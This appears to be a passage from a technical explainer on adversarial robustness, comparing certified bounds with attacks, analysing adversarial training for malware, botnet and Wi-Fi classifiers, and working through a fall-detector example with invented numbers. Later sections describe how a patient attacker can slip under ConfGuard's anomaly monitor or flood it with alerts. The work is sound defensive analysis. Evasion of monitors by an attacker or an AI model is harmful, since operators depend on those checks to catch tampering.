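Recent comparisons often find a wide gap between attack results and certified bounds. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) tested networks that estimate how far an image of a handwritten digit has been rotated. The smallest harmful perturbation that PGD found was on average 3.4 times as long as the certified radius, and for most images the ratio was between 2 and 5. The true limit lies between the two lengths.

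The gap can also grow with the budget, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found for networks that label every pixel in an image. It suggests that the certificates become less precise at larger budgets, partly because they allow for output changes that no real perturbation could cause. It adds that the attacks may also miss the worst case, so improving either method could narrow the gap.

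Some published gaps between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy compare different measures. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found a gap of up to 30 points, with accuracy under attack the higher figure, and attributes its size to using only 200 noisy copies. It also warns that accuracy under attack counts only examples the classifier originally got right, while certified accuracy counts all examples. The attack limits the change to each feature, whereas the certificate limits the total length of the change across all features. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) compares the same two kinds of limit on images.

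As with the second Wi-Fi transmitter, a limit on the total length of the change differs greatly from a limit on the change to each feature when there are many features. A certificate for a total length of 0.01 would cover only a tiny part of the changes available to an attacker who can alter every feature by up to 0.01.

A certificate guarantees only that nearby inputs get the same label, and that label may be wrong. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, points out that an input an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. This does not affect a bound that a defender calculates from clean test recordings with known labels. But if a live Wi-Fi system reports "walking" with a certified radius of 0.59, the person may still have fallen, because an attacker may have moved the features further than that before the system classified them.

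## How should a defender use the bound?

A defender who has proved an upper limit on the worst-case error can compare it with the damage they can tolerate. If the limit is tolerable and containment holds, every attacker inside the reachable set is tolerable too, and the defender doesn't need to build a transmitter to check. If the limit is too high, a real attacker might still do very little of that damage, so the defender has to try a realistic attack, improve the classifier, or repeat the calculation with a reachable set closer to what the attacker can actually do.

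A defender needs a proof that damage stays tolerable before accepting a system, since a failed attack may just reflect a poor search. One realistic attack that does intolerable damage is enough to reject the system. A high success rate for a feature attack justifies neither decision, but it does show that no proof using the same reachable set can give a low limit on damage.

### A fall detector with invented numbers

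Suppose a care home uses Wi-Fi sensing to detect falls. The numbers here are invented. The home has 200 falls a year, and its managers can accept missing an average of 10, or 5%. With no attacker, the detector misses four a year, or 2%. The managers are worried about an attacker outside the building who has a transmitter of limited power, and their engineers have computed a reachable set that contains every change this attacker could make to the features.

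| Proved worst-case miss rate | Most missed falls in an average year | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8 | Acceptable against this attacker |
| 30% | 60 | Unknown until someone tries a realistic attack |

In the 30% case, the engineers could stage 100 falls while a transmitter attacks the detector. If the detector misses 20 of them, the managers should expect about 40 missed falls a year under that attack and should not rely on the detector. If it misses none, they can be 95% confident that this attack hides fewer than 3% of such falls, but a better attack could still hide up to 30%. The managers might reasonably use the detector anyway, but they would be relying on their engineers' skill as attackers.

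The 4% case also needs care. If the engineers got that figure by finding 20 vulnerable falls in a test set of 500, the true share among future falls could plausibly be 6%. That would mean 12 missed falls a year, which is over the limit, so they need a bigger test set.

Both rows also assume that someone attacks during every fall. If the attacker could be present for only 20 of the 200 falls, the detector would miss six of those at a 30% miss rate, plus about four of the other 180 without any attack. The total of 10 is just about tolerable. But this estimate holds only if the attacker cannot choose which falls to attack. Someone who causes the falls can choose the moment, and might hide all 20.

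None of these figures covers false alarms. An attacker who sets off the alarm every night may get the staff to switch the detector off, so the managers need a separate limit on false alarms.

### The dispute over worst-case access

Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to give the attacker direct access to the features. The main argument in favour is that the defender does not have to guess the attacker's hardware. A Wi-Fi sensor may stay on a wall for ten years, and nobody knows what radios or metasurfaces will be on sale by then. The old proof still covers a new device as long as the device cannot push the features outside the reachable set.

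Feature attacks also take less time and effort than realistic attacks. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) timed both kinds of attack on text classifiers, botnet detectors and malware detectors. They found that realistic attacks took 3.8 to 22,650 times as long to generate an example. At the upper end, PGD took 0.002 seconds to alter a malware feature vector, while an attack that rewrote the program took 45.3 seconds. At those rates, 1,500 examples would take three seconds with PGD and 19 hours with the realistic attack. Someone also has to design the realistic attack, and a malware attack has to run on an isolated virtual machine so that it does not infect the researcher's computer.

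The most common objection is that worst-case access overstates the risk, as Gopalakrishnan and Hailes themselves concluded for Wi-Fi. An upper bound can be too high and still be valid. It is a problem when someone reads it as a forecast and abandons a useful product, or pays for protection against signals that nobody can send.

A more serious problem is that the bound can rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Take the earlier pair of attackers with a budget of 1, where the physical attacker has to move a and b together, and suppose the defender has to choose between two classifiers for the same recordings:

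| Classifier's score | Clean scores | Feature attacker lowers the score by | Physical attacker lowers it by | Bound | Real damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a − 4b | All 4 | 5 | 0.71 | 100% | 0% |
| 2a + 2b | Half 2, half 3 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 50% | 50% |

A defender who chose between the two classifiers by the bound would pick 2a + 2b, the only one the physical attacker can fool.

A defender who assumes worst-case access can also misdirect effort by training the classifier to resist attacks that nobody can carry out. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that training against one kind of attack can make a classifier less robust to other kinds. For malware, they recommend training on the full range of changes that an attacker could make to a real program, and possibly only on those.

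Realistic tests, though, can understate the damage an attacker could do. *CaFA* re-examines an earlier finding that data-integrity rules make classifiers of tabular data more robust. In that earlier work, attacks that obeyed rules learned from the data succeeded at most 60% of the time. A better search under the same kind of rules raised the success rate to 87.6%, which suggests the rules had seemed protective largely because the earlier attack was weak.

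The case for assuming worst-case access is strong when a defender is deciding whether to accept a system, because if the overestimated damage is tolerable, the actual damage is too. The case is much weaker for choosing between classifiers. Researchers have been able to test whether the assumption helps with training.

### Does training against feature attacks stop real ones?

Adversarial training means attacking the classifier during training and teaching it to give the right label anyway. This requires many attacked examples, so it would help if unrealistic ones, which take little compute to generate, also protected against realistic attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on unrealistic attacks and measuring their accuracy under realistic ones. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on the same number of realistic examples.

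| Task and data | Ordinary training | Training on the cheap attack | Training on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Text, offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text, news topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

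Training that takes little compute worked for botnet detection, helped a little with text classification, and did almost nothing for malware detection. The paper's discussion gives slightly lower botnet figures than its table, but the conclusion is the same.

The three tasks are not equally good evidence about feature attackers. In the text experiments, the simpler attack swaps characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while the realistic one replaces words with synonyms. Both change the text itself, so neither is a feature attack. In the botnet experiments, the simpler attack is PGD on the features. The realistic attack, FENCE, also changes features but keeps them consistent with one another, so that the number of bytes still fits the number of packets. The 100% therefore shows that protection carried over from an unrestricted feature attack to a restricted one, and nobody sent any altered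 traffic.

Only the malware experiment compares a feature attack with changes to real objects. The realistic attack, AIMED, edits Windows programs and runs them to check that they still work. Low-compute training failed on this task. A more careful feature attack, which followed some of the rules that link the features, did no better, at 75.8%.

Using more of the easily generated examples did not lead to any real improvement either. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained the text classifiers for four times as long and gave the malware detector 6,000 examples instead of 1,500. They conclude that if such examples do not help on a small scale, they never will, but two tasks are limited evidence for so general a claim.

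#### Direction and size

To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the direction and size of the perturbations. They measured direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two perturbations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They measured size by dividing the perturbation's length by the distance to the nearest genuine example of the attacker's target class.

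| Task | Similarity of direction | Size, cheap attack | Size, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (two datasets) | 0.89 to 0.92 | 0.78 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Botnet (three datasets) | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The two attacks differed most on malware, where the unrealistic perturbations pointed in a rather different direction from the realistic ones and were about 2,000 times smaller. In the botnet data, both attacks relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

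The malware classifier seems to have failed because it learned to resist tiny changes, and the attacker's enormous ones fell outside that set. Gimenez and colleagues likewise criticise general-purpose defences for covering only small perturbations. The experiment is therefore good evidence against small budgets, but much weaker evidence about a feature attacker whose reachable set does contain the altered programs.

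Raising the limit alone would not have been enough, because PGD's perturbations stopped growing once the limit passed 0.1. The training may also have been less useful because the researchers computed the PGD examples on a separate neural network. They had to do this because the detector was a random forest, which has no gradients to follow.

Direction and size do not fully explain when training on easily generated examples helps. The two text attacks are about as similar on these measures as the two botnet attacks, yet such training helped far less for text. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that this is because the synonym attack reaches a wider variety of points. For positive film reviews, its examples were 72% more spread out than those of the character attack, so training on the character attack left many of them uncovered.

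### Telling the feature attacker what cannot change

If a feature attacker ignores the real task, one remedy is to add a few facts about that task. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tests this with four detectors of malicious PDF files. Two, SL2013 and Hidost, use a file's structure, meaning which kinds of object it contains and how they connect. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses content, such as the file's size and how often certain keywords appear.

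The real attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF, then opens the file in an isolated environment to check that it is still malicious. Tong and colleagues retrained the detectors either on this attack or on a feature attack, which could change any feature but was penalized for larger changes. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files and counted how many the detectors still caught.

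They also tested a feature attack that could not change certain *conserved features*. Changing one of these features alone breaks the malware. One example is the part of the file that holds a script and runs it when someone opens the document. Only eight of SL2013's 6,087 features are conserved.

| Detector | Original | Retrained on the feature attack | Same, with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
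|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

The plain feature attack was good enough for the content-based detectors but left a large gap for the structural ones. Holding seven or eight features fixed closed most or all of that gap.

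A weaker training attack gives a more robust detector. A plausible reason is that training against a feature attacker who can delete the malicious script teaches the detector not to rely on the script, which is the one piece of evidence a real attacker has to leave in place.

The conserved features are not enough by themselves. A version of SL2013 that used only those eight features resisted EvadeML completely, but in tests by Tong and colleagues it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a 4% false-positive rate. Hardening Hidost on features also made it noticeably worse at catching ordinary malware when false positives had to stay below 1%.

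#### Attacks that the defender did not train on

The best evidence for worst-case access comes from what happened next. Tong and colleagues attacked the retrained detectors with five methods that had played no part in the training. One of them, MalGAN, uses a neural network to choose harmless-looking features to add. Most of the detectors that had learned to resist EvadeML now failed on every file, while those trained on feature attacks with conserved features caught all of them. (The researchers did not build actual PDFs for MalGAN, but they argue that adding the corresponding objects would be easy.)

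Another attack wrote important keywords in a numerical code, which hid even the conserved features from PDFRate. The numerical version trained on EvadeML caught only 30% of these files, but the one trained on the plain feature attack caught all of them. The yes-or-no version trained with conserved features caught 98%, even though the attack changed the same features that training had treated as fixed. No proof would have covered that case, so the defender was better protected than the theory guaranteed.

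*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026) supports part of this for Android malware. It tested two attacks that both insert code from harmless apps into malware but choose the code differently. Training the detector on the paper's own attack, which learns its strategy by trial and error, kept the success rate of both attacks below 17%. Training on the older attack left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. The protection also weakened as attackers gained code fragments that the defender had not trained on.

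McFadden and colleagues also found that retraining a hardened detector on newly labelled apps restored its accuracy on current malware but eroded its robustness, unless the retraining accounted for attacks too. Their results confirm that training on one realistic attack can be too narrow. They did not test training on feature attacks, so the results don't show whether that would solve the problem.

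In the commercial antivirus study, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues cut the success rate of their attack from about 100% to about 0% with a few rounds of retraining on changes that a real program could produce. That is impressive against the changes on their list, but the Android results are a reason to worry about changes missing from it.

This suggests that a defender could start with a broad feature attacker, forbid only changes that are certainly impossible, and then test the trained classifier with several real attacks that were not used in training.

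### Adversarial training for Wi-Fi

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes further trained their five Wi-Fi classifiers on feature attacks with a 20 dB budget, then tested them against a stronger attack at 10 dB, which allows perturbations about three times as long.

| Task and data | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Activities, NTU-Fi | 95.2% | 36.3% |
| Activities, CSI-Bench | 84.4% | 9.0% |
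| Identification, NTU-Fi | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| Identification, CSI-Bench | 97.6% | 98.5% |

The activity results are poor partly because the test went well beyond the budget used in training. The study does not report how the same classifiers did at 20 dB, where the training should have helped most. The 36.3% is an average with a standard deviation of 41 points, so some of the five designs must have held up far better than others, and a defender would want to know which ones.

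The training probably contributed little to the identification results. Even without it, targeted attacks at 10 dB succeeded only 11.4% of the time on NTU-Fi and 1.4% on CSI-Bench. Accuracy also rises under attack, which suggests, as it did with randomized smoothing, that the two columns count different things.

Adversarial training did somewhat better than smoothing on NTU-Fi activities (36.3% against 28.6%) and worse on CSI-Bench (9.0% against 22.5%). The differences between classifiers are so large that neither method is clearly better.

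The training limited only the length of the perturbation and did not use the channel rules that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes applied to some of their attacks. Adding those rules could leave the classifier untrained against some attacks, because a radio attacker may be able to cause changes that the rules forbid. The PDF results may not apply here, because a script that the malware needs really is fixed.

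### Limiting the consequences

If no classifier gives a tolerable bound, the defender can try to make the classifier's errors less harmful. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) does this for industrial maintenance. A neural network estimates from sensor data how many more cycles an engine can run, and a language model then decides whether to order maintenance. An attacker who alters the sensor data can make a healthy engine look worn out or a failing one look healthy.

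The monitor relies on the fact that an engine's remaining life never goes up and falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. It takes the recent estimates it has accepted, subtracts from each the cycles that have passed since, and uses the median of the results as the expected value. It treats very high estimates slightly differently because the system caps remaining life at 125 cycles. If a new estimate is too far from the expected value, the monitor passes the decision to a person.

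Suppose the history implies 80 cycles and the monitor tolerates a difference of 20, so any estimate outside 60 to 100 raises an alert. If the honest estimate would have been 78, an undetected attacker can lower it by at most 18 or raise it by at most 22. Arunkumar and colleagues prove that, in general, the largest undetected shift is the distance from the honest estimate to the expected value, in the direction of the attack, plus the tolerance. A separate check near zero can further tighten the limit on downward shifts. The limit does not depend on the perturbation budget, so it holds even if the defender chose the wrong ε. It assumes that the attacker cannot alter the monitor or its settings.

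The test of the monitor used 10,196 stretches of data from 100 simulated jet engines. When the only defense was a check that the estimate lay in a fixed physical range, an attacker who stayed undetected could trigger unnecessary maintenance in 52.9% of cases where the engine was healthy. The monitor reduced this to 4.6%. It also stopped the attacker from hiding an imminent failure, which the fixed range had allowed in 15.1% of cases. The monitor sent 2.7% of the unattacked cases to a person.

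Adversarial training cut the success rate of a fixed, precomputed perturbation from 70.2% to 3.7%, but an attacker who adapted to the training succeeded 48.5% of the time.

The 4.6% applies to an attacker who gets a single attempt against an untampered history. A patient attacker can shift each estimate by slightly less than the monitor detects, and each accepted estimate then shifts the expected value. In the worst case, this attacker could trigger unnecessary maintenance in 63.8% of the healthy cases, although doing so for an engine rated at 125 cycles would take at least four readings in a row. Resetting the history at a trusted inspection every 25 cycles lowered the figure to 48.0%. Inspections every 50 cycles were too infrequent to help.

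An attacker can also set off the monitor on purpose. In one test, this sent 96.1% of decisions to a person, which would be more than the maintenance staff could handle. Arunkumar and colleagues offer no defence against this, though the operator would know that something was wrong.

The method does not carry over directly to a fall detector. Remaining life has to follow a predictable course, but a person can go from walking to lying on the floor in a second. A classifier's probabilities also lie between 0 and 1 whether or not someone has tampered with its input. The care home would have to limit the harm in some other way.

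The care home could, for example, add a floor sensor on a separate wired system that the attacker cannot reach. Suppose this sensor catches 90% of falls. The Wi-Fi detector with the 30% bound could still miss 60 falls a year, but if the floor sensor works as well on those as on any others, only six would go undetected, which is within the limit of 10. If the two systems tend to miss the same falls, the floor sensor's 20 misses might all be among the 60, and 20 falls a year would go undetected. The managers would have to check for this overlap before relying on the lower figure. They could also have staff look in on every resident every two hours, so that nobody lies on the floor for longer than that, whatever the attacker does to the features.
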